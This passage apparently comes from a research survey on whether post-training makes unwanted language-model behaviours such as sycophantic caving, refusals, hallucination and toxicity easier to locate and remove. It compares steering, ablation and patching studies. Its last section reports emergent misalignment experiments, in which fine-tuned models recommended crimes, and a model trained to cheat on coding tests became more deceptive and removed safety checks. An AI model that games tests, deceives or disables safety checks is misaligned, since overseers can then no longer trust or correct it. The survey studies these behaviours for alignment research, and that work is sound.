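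For each kind of cue, Gupta and colleagues took the difference in means between questions where the model flipped and questions where it resisted. They then subtracted this direction at every layer, at the position where the model gives its answer, and tested the result on datasets they had not used to find the direction. For each model, they chose the strength that corrected the most flips while leaving at least 90% of the correct answers on resisted questions unchanged. This is close to the fixed-damage comparison in section 1.

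| Qwen2.5 7B | Flips corrected | Flips corrected by a random direction | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.5% | about 0.7% | 93.6% |
| Tuned | 20.1% | about 4.7% | 94.8% |

With the effect of a random direction subtracted, the intervention corrected about 15% of flips in the tuned model and about 5% in the base model, and did similar damage in both. This favours the claim, and a low baseline cannot explain the difference.

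The result comes from one pair, and the tuned models differed from each other about as much as the base model differed from its tuned version. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the same method corrected only 7.4% of flips, barely more than in the Qwen2.5 base model. Gupta and colleagues tried seven strengths, most of them double the one before, so the best strength for the base model may lie between two of them. They also counted a flip as corrected only if the model returned to the right answer, so moving the base model from one wrong answer to another did not count. Even in the tuned Qwen2.5 model, about 80% of the flips remained.

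Tuning also seems to have changed how the models represent these cues. Gupta and colleagues took the questions on which each tuned model had flipped or resisted, fed them to the base model, and checked whether the base model's activations separated the two groups. They scored this by how often a flipped question ranked above a resisted one, where 0.5 is chance. Some questions are simply harder than others, so they repeated the test with the cues taken out. In the four base models that rarely flipped, the cues improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.09. In the tuned models, the directions beat chance by 0.20 to 0.31. The base and tuned directions were nearly perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10 in those four families and 0.19 in Qwen2.5. (Base and tuned models can still share attention heads that drive sycophancy, as the next section describes.)

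In OLMo 2 7B, which has intermediate checkpoints, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, when the flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7%. The directions after that stage already closely resembled the final ones. In these models, giving in to hints therefore comes mostly from tuning, which is where the theoretical argument for easy removal is strongest. Qwen2.5 is the exception, but Gupta and colleagues note that its makers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, which may be why the base model gives in so readily.

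### Topics, toxicity and stereotypes

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the claim. It tests three steering methods on four matched pairs of base and tuned models: Qwen3 at 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 3B. The first method adds a difference in mean activations. The second adds a vector taken from a classifier that separates text with a concept from text without it. The third learns a scaling and a shift that make one set of activations resemble the other.

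In the main experiment, the researchers tried to make the models write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, in response to prompts like "Tell a story". They collected 1,000 continuations for each combination of model, method and concept, and another model graded these from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the prompt. Its scores for concept and fluency agreed reasonably well with the researchers' ratings of 1,200 continuations.

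Steering often worked in the base models, but it badly degraded the text. One continuation from SmolLM3 repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". In the tuned models, steering almost completely failed. Concept scores were barely higher than without steering, and most of the text was indistinguishable from ordinary output. When asked to imagine a world, one tuned model described a world with no visible effect from the steering. Steering was also less effective in larger Qwen3 models.

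To test removal, Macocco and colleagues built the interventions from about 350 toxic passages and a similar number of harmless ones, then tried them on prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. Steering was again less effective in the tuned models, but the difference was smaller, and it usually reduced toxicity at least mildly. It also reduced toxicity more than prompting or light fine-tuning, although both had worked better than steering for injecting concepts. Because the goal here was to remove an undesirable behaviour, this smaller difference bears more directly on the claim than the failure to inject the concept of carrots. However, tuning usually discourages toxic language, so the tuned models may have been less toxic before steering.

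Differences in set-up could account for some of the failure. The tuned models received all text in a chat format, including the sentences used to find the directions, which appeared as replies to "Tell me something". Two of the three methods used activations from only the last token, which in a chat format may be a formatting marker. But the third method averaged over all tokens and did little better. The steering may also have been too weak, since the tuned models' fluency stayed close to the maximum. Stronger steering might have injected more of the concept. Macocco and colleagues recommend adjusting the settings to each model and goal where the method allows it.

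In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, presented at a 2025 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed the stereotypes in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. This side effect is especially troubling because a summary score can hide it.

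For example, suppose a model completes a sentence with a stereotype 50% of the time, with the opposite of the stereotype 30% of the time and with something irrelevant 20% of the time. Steering then turns three quarters of the irrelevant completions into the opposite of the stereotype. The model now looks less biased, because stereotypes make up 53% of its relevant completions, down from 62.5%, but it still produces them 50% of the time.

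### Whether fine-tuning crowds the activations

Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning increases anisotropy, the tendency of activations to concentrate in a few directions. Behaviours would then overlap more, so steering one would disturb others.

The size of this effect depends on how severe the crowding is. Suppose activations spread evenly over k dimensions and hardly at all over the rest. Two unrelated directions within that space then have a typical cosine of about

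1/√k

This is 0.1 for k = 100 and 0.2 for k = 25. By the calculation in section 2, ablating one direction would weaken an unrelated feature by about 1% or 4%, respectively. Steering at the feature's own strength would shift its readout by 10% or 20%. Crowding could plausibly spoil steering, but only if it left perhaps a hundred dimensions or fewer in use.

Crowding can also distort the direction itself. A difference in means comes from a limited number of examples, so it contains random error, and the error is largest where activations vary most. With n examples in each group and a standard deviation of σ along some direction, the typical error along that direction is

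σ√(2/n)

If σ is 10 and n is 100, this is about 1.4. A real difference of 1 between the groups would then be smaller than the error along this unrelated direction, and steering would push the model mostly the wrong way. More examples would reduce the error.

Another form of anisotropy is less of a problem. Activations may all share a large constant part m. If the average is m + a with the behaviour and m + b without it, the difference in means is

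v = (m + a) − (m + b) = a − b

The shared part cancels, so a model can still yield clean directions even if it looks highly anisotropic because its activations all point roughly the same way.

It isn't clear that fine-tuning increases anisotropy in the first place. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured it with effective rank. If pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along the i-th main direction, the effective rank is

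exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Effective rank is 100 for an even spread over 100 directions, and about 1.4 for two directions with shares of 90% and 10%. The team measured it as Llama 3.1 8B went through the three stages of training that produced Tülu 3.1. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during preference training, so the activations spread over more directions. It fell only during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The hypothesis requires effective rank to fall, but it rose during the two most common kinds of fine-tuning. However, the team measured one series of models at the last layer, whereas researchers often steer in the middle of the network.

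In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked instead at individual coordinates of the residual stream whose average activation is unusually far from zero. These made up about 5% of the coordinates in Qwen2.5 1.5B after supervised fine-tuning. Removing them raised perplexity from 10 to over a million, while removing the same number of random coordinates raised it only to 35. An intervention that disturbs these coordinates could therefore do great damage. Supervised fine-tuning changed which coordinates belonged to the group more than reinforcement learning did, but this doesn't mean that crowding increased. A difference in means also cancels these large averages, provided they are the same with and without the behaviour.

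The main directions of variation may matter less for the model's abilities than these coordinates do. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues deleted the ten largest of these directions from the last layer of Pythia 1B, a small base model, its accuracy on science questions barely changed. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy from 84% to 23%. So the term "anisotropy" can refer to parts of the activations that differ greatly in importance. Neither study measured the side effects of steering, so the proposed link between anisotropy and misdirected steering remains untested.

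The stereotype result may have a simpler explanation. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked social bias through hundreds of checkpoints in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, and later training changed the overall level little. They also studied three matched pairs of small base and tuned models. They added noise to the word that names a social group, then restored activations at one place at a time to see where the bias returned. The restored activations came either from the same model or from the other model in the pair. Tuning largely preserved the pattern of places that contributed to the bias.

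A stereotype in a tuned model usually comes from the base model, so there is no reason to expect fine-tuning to have concentrated it in a small, separate part of the model. But fine-tuning may have changed other behaviours that use the same directions, which would make an intervention less precise even if anisotropy did not increase overall.

### Why the results conflict

| Study | Target | Goal | Worked better in |
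|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Analogies | Add | Tuned |
| Herring and colleagues | Refusals | Remove | Tuned |
| Gupta and colleagues | Giving in to hints | Remove | Tuned |
| Macocco and colleagues | Topics | Add | Base |
| Macocco and colleagues | Toxicity | Remove | Base, by less |
| Raedler and colleagues | Stereotypes | Remove | Base |

Studies that added a behaviour and studies that removed one appear on both sides of the conflict, so this difference does not explain it. Within a single study, however, Macocco and colleagues found a much larger disadvantage for tuned models when adding topics than when removing toxicity. A tuned model has learned to answer the prompt, which conflicts with adding an unrelated topic but usually not with removing toxicity. Their result for adding topics therefore probably overstates how hard it is to remove bad behaviour from a tuned model.

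The scoring method explains part of Xu's result. A reply with perfect fluency and relevance but no analogy gets a combined score of 2.14 on a scale that starts at 1, which is higher than any steered Gemma 2 base model scored. A tuned model that was unaffected by the intervention could therefore outscore them. Macocco and colleagues scored the concept separately, so such a model failed on that measure. The two studies might disagree less under a common scoring system, although the KL measurements suggest that the Gemma 2 base models did respond weakly.

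The measure of damage also matters. Many steering studies use perplexity, but Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and graded fluency across their experiments. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can score well on perplexity. The share of distinct words had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Herring and colleagues' quality measure also detects repetition, but it would miss the loss of an unrelated ability if the model's replies stayed fluent, which is the kind of side effect that Raedler and colleagues describe.

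Many base models rarely showed the behaviour before any intervention. These low baselines explain why ablation appeared to do nothing in most of the base models that Herring and colleagues tested, and why Gupta and colleagues could test removal in only one. They can't be the whole explanation, because in the two cases where a base model showed the behaviour fairly often, refusals in Qwen2.5 72B and flips in Qwen2.5 7B, the intervention still removed a larger share from the tuned version. Both cases come from the same family, though, and its base models have already seen instruction data. Low baselines also don't explain why steering worked better in base models for topics, toxicity and stereotypes.

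The results vary most consistently with the type of behaviour. Refusing a request and giving in to a user's hint are ways of responding to a person that tuning creates or greatly strengthens, and interventions on them worked better in tuned models. Toxic language, stereotypes and knowledge of carrots come from pretraining, and interventions on them worked better in base models. The theoretical argument would predict this difference if fine-tuning concentrates only what it adds. Analogies are harder to classify because models can learn them from pretraining text, but using one in an answer may depend on tuning. The scoring favoured the tuned models anyway.

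*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) also found that steering succeeded much more often with some types of behaviour than with others. It tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impressions of public figures. The effect on traits typically rose with steering strength and then fell, which is another reason not to compare models at a single strength. Steering was no more likely to work when the direction clearly separated examples with the behaviour from examples without it, so finding such a direction in a base or tuned model is weak evidence that the behaviour is easy to remove.

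Grouping five studies by type of behaviour after seeing their results is risky, because with so few cases some grouping will usually fit. The type of behaviour also overlaps with its baseline rate, since a behaviour that tuning creates is nearly always rare in the base model. Separating the effects of type and baseline rate would take more cases like Qwen2.5 7B, where the base model already shows the behaviour often, preferably from model families that keep instruction data out of pretraining.

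## Internal components compared before and after post-training

Post-training is the training that turns a base model into a finished chat model. If it builds new components for an unwanted behaviour, researchers could delete them without affecting anything the base model could already do. If it strengthens components that the base model already uses, deleting them also removes whatever else they do. The experiments in the last section compared whole models, so their results are consistent with either case. Several recent studies trace sycophancy and false answers to particular attention heads or neurons in a tuned model, then look for the same ones in its base model and mostly find them.

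### Activation patching

The usual tool for this is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to find out what causes an output. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the user suggests a wrong answer. They then rerun it on the prompt with the suggestion, replacing one component's output with its output from the other prompt. If the model goes back to the right answer, that component carried some of the suggestion's influence.

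To measure the effect, let Δ be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the suggested one. The effect of a patch is

(Δ_patched − Δ_suggestion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_suggestion)

If Δ is 4 without the suggestion and −2 with it, and patching one head raises Δ to 1, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5. An effect of 1 means the patch completely undoes the suggestion's influence on Δ.

Ablating a head removes its whole output, whereas patching changes only the part that depends on the suggestion, because the two prompts are otherwise the same. Patching is therefore good for finding causes but poor for predicting side effects. It is also hard to use as a fix, since someone would have to supply a version of each prompt without the suggestion.

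### Heads that follow cues

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used patching to study caving, where a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one suggested by a cue (a "flip" in the last section). They tested the three kinds of cue described there and a fourth, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They patched heads one at a time, ranked them by how many cases each reversed, and then patched the top eight together. In the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, this reversed 69% to 92% of cases across the four kinds of cue, while patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The mechanism was less compact in Qwen2.5 14B, where patching the top eight heads reversed 44% of cases and patching the top sixteen reversed only 58%.

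Prompt format can distort comparisons between these models and their base versions. The earlier study described in the last section, by members of the same team, found that four of five base models hardly ever gave in to cues, which suggested that tuning creates the behaviour. The new study shows that chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, can produce this result on its own. Most of the base models rarely answer correctly in that format, so they have few correct answers to give up. The table shows how often each model gave in on questions that it and its partner both answered correctly without the cue.

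| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Base, chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In plain text, base models often gave in to hints, and tuning significantly reduced this in four of the six pairs. Tuning increased it only in OLMo 2, and that increase was no longer significant when the team scored written answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters. So tuning seems to have carried an existing behaviour into a new format. Giving in to hints probably doesn't belong among the behaviours that tuning creates, where the last section tentatively placed it. The earlier study found that base and tuned directions were nearly perpendicular,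 but the behaviour could still have carried over, because the same heads can write different directions when their inputs change.

The team also tested whether tuning had altered the heads themselves. In the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3, which is made from Llama 3.1 8B, they took six of the cue-following heads and restored the base model's values for the weights that determine what each head attends to and what it outputs. The caving rate barely changed, going from 80% to between 81% and 82%. By contrast, copying the first twelve layers of the supervised model into the base model raised the base model's caving rate from 21% to 90%. The important changes therefore seem to lie outside the heads, in the layers that supply their input.

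One test, which reset one attention layer at a time to its output without the cue, comes close to comparing removal directly. In five pairs of base and tuned models, resetting the most effective layer removed an average of 51% of caving in the base models and 54% in the tuned ones. The estimates for individual pairs were imprecise, and the base models received plain text while the tuned ones received chat format, but the result gives no sign that tuning made caving easier to remove.

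### How little it takes to activate the heads

If a base model already has these heads, it should need little training to cave in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. On a fixed set of questions, the models chose the suggested wrong option 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the full supervised model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Models trained on 200 coding examples did so 81% to 91% of the time. Patching the eight heads they had found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of the caving in the models trained on general examples, so the short training appears to have activated existing heads.

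The lightly trained models were not necessarily more sycophantic than the full one, since these percentages include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway. Without a cue, the lightly trained models answered only about half of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the full model.

The base model could also cave without further training. Placing eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question raised its rate of caving from 22% to 69%. This effect depended on the chat format. In a test on 41 questions that the base model could answer after either the dialogue or the same text without chat roles, it caved in 46% of cases after the dialogue and in none after the text without roles.

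Adding a single direction to the base model's activations had a similar effect. The researchers calculated this direction by subtracting the base model's average activations at layer 12 from the supervised model's, using prompts without cues. With the direction added, the base model chose the suggested option 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the supervised model and about 18% for the base model with a random direction added.

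The direction came from prompts with no cues in them, so it probably represents something closer to answering as an assistant than to agreeing with the user, even though it looks like the compact representation that would make a behaviour easy to remove. With the direction added, the base model answered 40% of questions correctly in chat format, compared with about 3% on related sets of questions without it. Subtracting the direction from a tuned model might therefore reduce caving mainly by making the model worse at answering questions, but this is untested because the experiment only added the direction.

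### Heads that carry an opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated the heads that pick up a user's opinion from those that produce an answer. They gave tuned models science questions with and without a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". A third version had no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter. Patching between the versions showed which heads respond to an opinion and which matter whenever the answer changes.

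In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the opinion heads were in the first 17 layers and the answer heads were in later ones. On questions chosen because the opinion had changed the model's answer, patching four opinion heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was more spread out in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, where patching ten heads left 18.6% and 23% of answers sycophantic.

The team then repeated the search in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The two versions shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. The late heads had almost identical effects in the two models, averaging 0.117 in one and 0.118 in the other. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads averaged 0.116, while the same heads averaged 0.051 in the base model. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened the early heads, which carry the user's opinion, and left the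 late heads, which retrieve answers, unchanged.

The size of the increase is uncertain. Picking the heads that were strongest after tuning tends to exaggerate how much they grew. Across all the early heads, each additional unit of effect in the base model corresponded to only about 1.33 additional units in the tuned model. The tuned model also read prompts in chat format while the base model read plain text, and the caving experiments show how much prompt format can affect results.

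Chen and colleagues also ablated the opinion heads in the tuned models, one at a time. In Llama, removing a single head raised accuracy on questions with a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6. The largest gains in Mistral and Gemma were 16 and 18 points, with losses of up to about 5. Removing several heads together eliminated most of the sycophancy in Llama with a small loss of accuracy. The team measured damage only on the same kind of science question. They also didn't ablate the heads in the base models, so it's unclear whether tuning improved the trade-off.

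Single heads mattered much less in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. In four of five models, ablating the best of 40 to 50 heads lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head. In the fifth, OLMo 2 7B, ablating the best head lowered caving from 58% to 48% but also lowered accuracy without a cue from 100% to 83%. Gupta and colleagues replaced each head's output with an average, whereas Chen and colleagues set it to zero. The two teams also used different cues and questions, and neither tested which difference explains the disagreement.

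Even a successful ablation might leave other forms of sycophancy in place. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", just four of the ten strongest early heads in Llama were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several of the other six seemed to suppress the model's original answer instead of carrying a new one.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six tuned models for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They trained a classifier on how much each neuron contributed to the answers, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand remained, and these predicted hallucinations on trivia questions with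 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for random sets of the same size.

To test whether the neurons influence behaviour, the team multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. Lower factors generally had the opposite effect, though not consistently. The team concludes that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that hallucination is one result. It also warns that simply suppressing them isn't an adequate fix, because suppression has to be balanced against the model's helpfulness.

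Two findings suggest that the neurons originate in pretraining. First, classifiers trained on the tuned models also predicted hallucinations in all six base models, well above chance and without retraining. Second, tuning changed these neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. In Mistral Small 24B, they were on average more stable than 97% of the other neurons, but in other models the average was as low as about 58%, compared with 50% for a typical neuron.

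This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the attention heads. A neuron can keep the same weights but play a different role if its inputs change. The study also didn't scale the neurons in the base models, so it shows that the neurons predict hallucination there, but not whether they cause it.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Their results confirmed the prediction but cast doubt on the location. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 neurons they found were highly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a penalty of this kind tends to keep one and drop the rest, and the choice can depend on small details of the data. Resampling the data produced sets that overlapped only moderately, and no neuron was selected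 for all three question sets. The chosen neurons were therefore useful indicators, but others might have served as well.

Cavus and colleagues also found a statistically significant effect when they set the neurons to zero, which they take as confirmation that the set as a whole influences behaviour. However, the effect was small and in the wrong direction for reducing hallucinations. Zeroing the neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The scoring may have counted refusals as errors, in which case part of the fall could come from the model declining to guess. The team didn't test whether the intervention damaged general abilities.

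Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, had even less success with removal. They studied five tuned models in six subject areas, including law, finance and computer code. The classifiers ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one 78% of the time in the subject they were trained on, but only 56% of the time in a different one, where chance is 50%. Setting the neurons to zero in three of the models changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Gao and colleagues measured compliance after scaling the neurons, so the two results don't directly conflict. But Vaddi and Vaddi's result does mean that a small set of neurons can predict a behaviour well and still be nearly useless for removing it.

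### What shared components mean for finding and removing a behaviour

Strengthening a component makes it easier to find by patching, because the number of examples needed to distinguish an effect from noise falls with the square of the effect's size. If Chen and colleagues' figures of 0.051 for the base model and 0.116 for the tuned model are right, and the noise is similar, the tuned model needs about a fifth as many examples. However, patching also found most of the same heads in the base model, so the advantage of the tuned model may mainly be that it requires fewer examples.

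Comparing the two models' weights could mislead a search for these components. The hallucination neurons changed less than most, and restoring the base model's weights in the cue-following heads did almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues found another upstream change in two models whose final stage of reinforcement learning had made cues more influential. Restoring the attention patterns from before that stage in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend most to the cued letter, undid 72% of the increase in the influence of suggested answers in one model and 61% in the other. A search for the largest weight changes could therefore find what strengthened a behaviour but miss the heads that carry it.

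That swap also left answers to questions without a cue correct, so developers with an earlier version of the model may be able to undo the strengthening of a behaviour with little effect on other answers. But there was little to undo here, since the final stage had raised the probability of the suggested answer by only 7 to 8 percentage points on similar questions, and the underlying behaviour remained.

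Strengthening a head's contribution to an unwanted behaviour makes removal less damaging only if its contribution to useful abilities grows by a smaller factor. Suppose a head contributes s to the behaviour and u to useful abilities, and tuning multiplies s by g but leaves u unchanged. Ablating the head then removes gs of the behaviour instead of s, with the same loss u. With g = 0.116/0.051, or about 2.3, ablation removes 2.3 times as much of the behaviour per unit of damage. If tuning also multiplies u by g, the advantage disappears. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports such even strengthening in Qwen3 4B, where 189 heads help the model learn labels from examples in its prompt. After post-training, the influences of the examples and of the labels' ordinary meanings were both about 2.5 times larger, so the balance between them hardly changed.

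Undoing only the strengthening, by multiplying the head's entire output by 1/g, returns the behaviour to its level in the base model but still removes a fraction 1 − 1/g of the head's useful output (56% for g = 2.3). Deleting a new component that has no other function would restore the base level without this loss.

The share of the behaviour removed follows a different rule. If other components contribute t to the behaviour, ablating the strengthened head removes

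gs / (gs + t)

If s and t both equal 1, the share is 50% in the base model and 70% in a tuned model with g = 2.3. If tuning strengthens the other components by the same factor, the share stays at 50%. Tuning can therefore concentrate a behaviour without building anything new, if it strengthens some components more than others.

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving three pairs of base and tuned models identical plain text containing a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and recording how often each model repeated it. The most important attention heads were largely the same before and after tuning, although the connections between them overlapped less. The researchers then ablated the five heads that did most to make each model follow the text. The share of repetition removed is the drop in how often the model repeated the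 false statement, divided by the starting rate.

| Model | Base, starting rate | Base, share removed | Tuned, starting rate | Tuned, share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 46% | 26.3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 64% | 22.0% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 95% | 36.9% | 92% |

Ablating random heads from the same part of the network had almost no effect on average. Ablating the selected heads removed a slightly smaller share of the behaviour in the tuned model of every pair. Both models showed the behaviour often enough to test and received the same prompts, so this result counts against the general claim that tuning makes undesirable behaviours easier to localise and remove. But tuning had weakened this behaviour, so the result doesn't show what happens when tuning strengthens one. Pandere and colleagues didn't measure damage to other abilities.

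Removing an undesirable behaviour can do unavoidable damage when a useful behaviour depends on the same mechanism. A model that ignores every suggestion from a user can't use the correct ones. Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma 2 2B's attention to the cue to a tenth of its normal strength, which removed 75% of the caving that wrong cues had added and 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 85% and 60%. Ablating neurons to remove sycophantic capitulation can also do damage, but here the damage would remain even if researchers had located the mechanism perfectly, because the model uses it to follow both good and bad advice.

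## Experiments that implant broad misalignment and then remove it

In the last two sections, researchers tried to remove behaviours that the models already had. Researchers can instead implant a behaviour by fine-tuning, so they know when it appeared and have a copy of the model from just before. They have often done this with emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. Several teams then removed most of it, and in a few cases nearly all of it, by changing one direction or a small number of attention heads. These results are some of the best evidence that fine-tuning leaves behaviours easy to remove. However, the experiments all repaired versions of chat models, so they don't show that a base model would have been harder to repair.

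### Producing and scoring misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The apparent intent behind the examples therefore seemed to matter as well as their content.

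Wang and colleagues later produced the effect by training models on wrong advice about eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Many experiments on open models use three other datasets, which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

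Another language model usually scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish out of the count, but it can also make an intervention look better than it is. For example, if 30 of 100 replies are coherent and misaligned, an intervention that makes 20 of them incoherent lowers the misalignment rate from 30% to 10% without making any reply more aligned.

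The rate also depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20% of replies misaligned on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately on 3,202 test items and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours they showed. An intervention that brings the rate on a few questions close to zero might therefore leave deception or sycophancy in place. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests, it scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

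Emergent misalignment is also fragile. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the trained task. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues cut misalignment by 52.5% on average by changing the format of training examples but not their content, for instance by turning medical advice into code. Because emergent misalignment is so easily disrupted, random controls are especially important in experiments that try to remove it.

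### A direction from the model's own answers

Soligo and colleagues (2025) carried out the best-known removal experiment on versions of Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. They fine-tuned one version on bad medical advice, using rank-32 LoRA on all 336 weight matrices, and 18.8% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They calculated a difference-in-means direction between misaligned and aligned answers at each of the model's 48 layers. Adding the direction for one middle layer to the original chat model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned.

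To remove the misalignment, they extracted directions from a simpler medical model with only nine rank-1 LoRA additions, each attached to the feed-forward block of a different layer. This model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Ablating each layer's own direction reduced that to 0%, and ablating a single direction reduced it to 1%. They then ablated a direction from this model in another model, which was trained on extreme sports with all 336 additions. Misalignment fell by 78%, from 20.2% to 4.5%. The direction therefore worked on a model with different training data and a much larger weight change. Because the rates count only coherent answers, they don't show how much the ablation damaged the models.

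One of their models had only one rank-1 addition, which makes it possible to see exactly what fine-tuning added. The addition's output always lies along a single direction, b, and the theory in section 2 suggests ablating b. But the cosine between b and the difference-in-means direction at the same layer was only 0.04. Two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so b and the difference-in-means direction looked almost unrelated.

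The two directions were more closely related than their cosine of 0.04 would imply. Removing the difference-in-means direction from b took away only 0.16% of b's squared length, since 0.04² is 0.0016, but it reduced misalignment by 30%. Ablating the same direction from the residual stream at that layer alone reduced misalignment by 76%, and ablating it at all layers reduced misalignment by 98%. When Soligo and colleagues added each direction separately, the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine of 0.42, so later layers seem to convert different inputs into similar effects. A researcher who compared the directions only by cosine could therefore miss one that affects misalignment.

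The nine-addition model also partly separated narrow from broad misalignment. Two of its additions were mainly associated with bad medical answers, while six others were associated with misalignment on other subjects. Steering with subsets of these additions supported this division. It might therefore be possible to remove broad misalignment without changing everything the model learned about medicine, although the classifiers that distinguished the kinds of answer were only 60% to 69% accurate.

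### Features in GPT-4o

To find directions that control misalignment, Wang and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on middle-layer activations from the GPT-4o base model. They then ran the chat version of GPT-4o and the misaligned models derived from it on 44 prompts, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most in the misaligned models. By steering with these features, they identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

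They call the strongest of these the toxic persona feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. How much its activity increased also distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones in every subject the team examined.

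Because the dictionary came from the base model, the direction probably existed before any post-training. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies such a character because this makes the narrow bad answers more likely, and that the character also produces other bad behaviour. This would explain how a narrow dataset can have broad effects, but it would also mean that fine-tuning did not create a separate component.

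No single feature accounted for all the bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations to break the law but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No misaligned model showed the same mix of behaviours that steering with any one feature produced. Some human-written training datasets made GPT-4o more misaligned, but only as it became less coherent, and this happened with harmless data too. The toxic persona feature was not very active in the resulting models, so subtracting it would probably have helped little.

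OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features whose activity had fallen during the harmful training. Restoring the feature that had fallen most brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. The other features that reduced misalignment when restored all increased incoherence.

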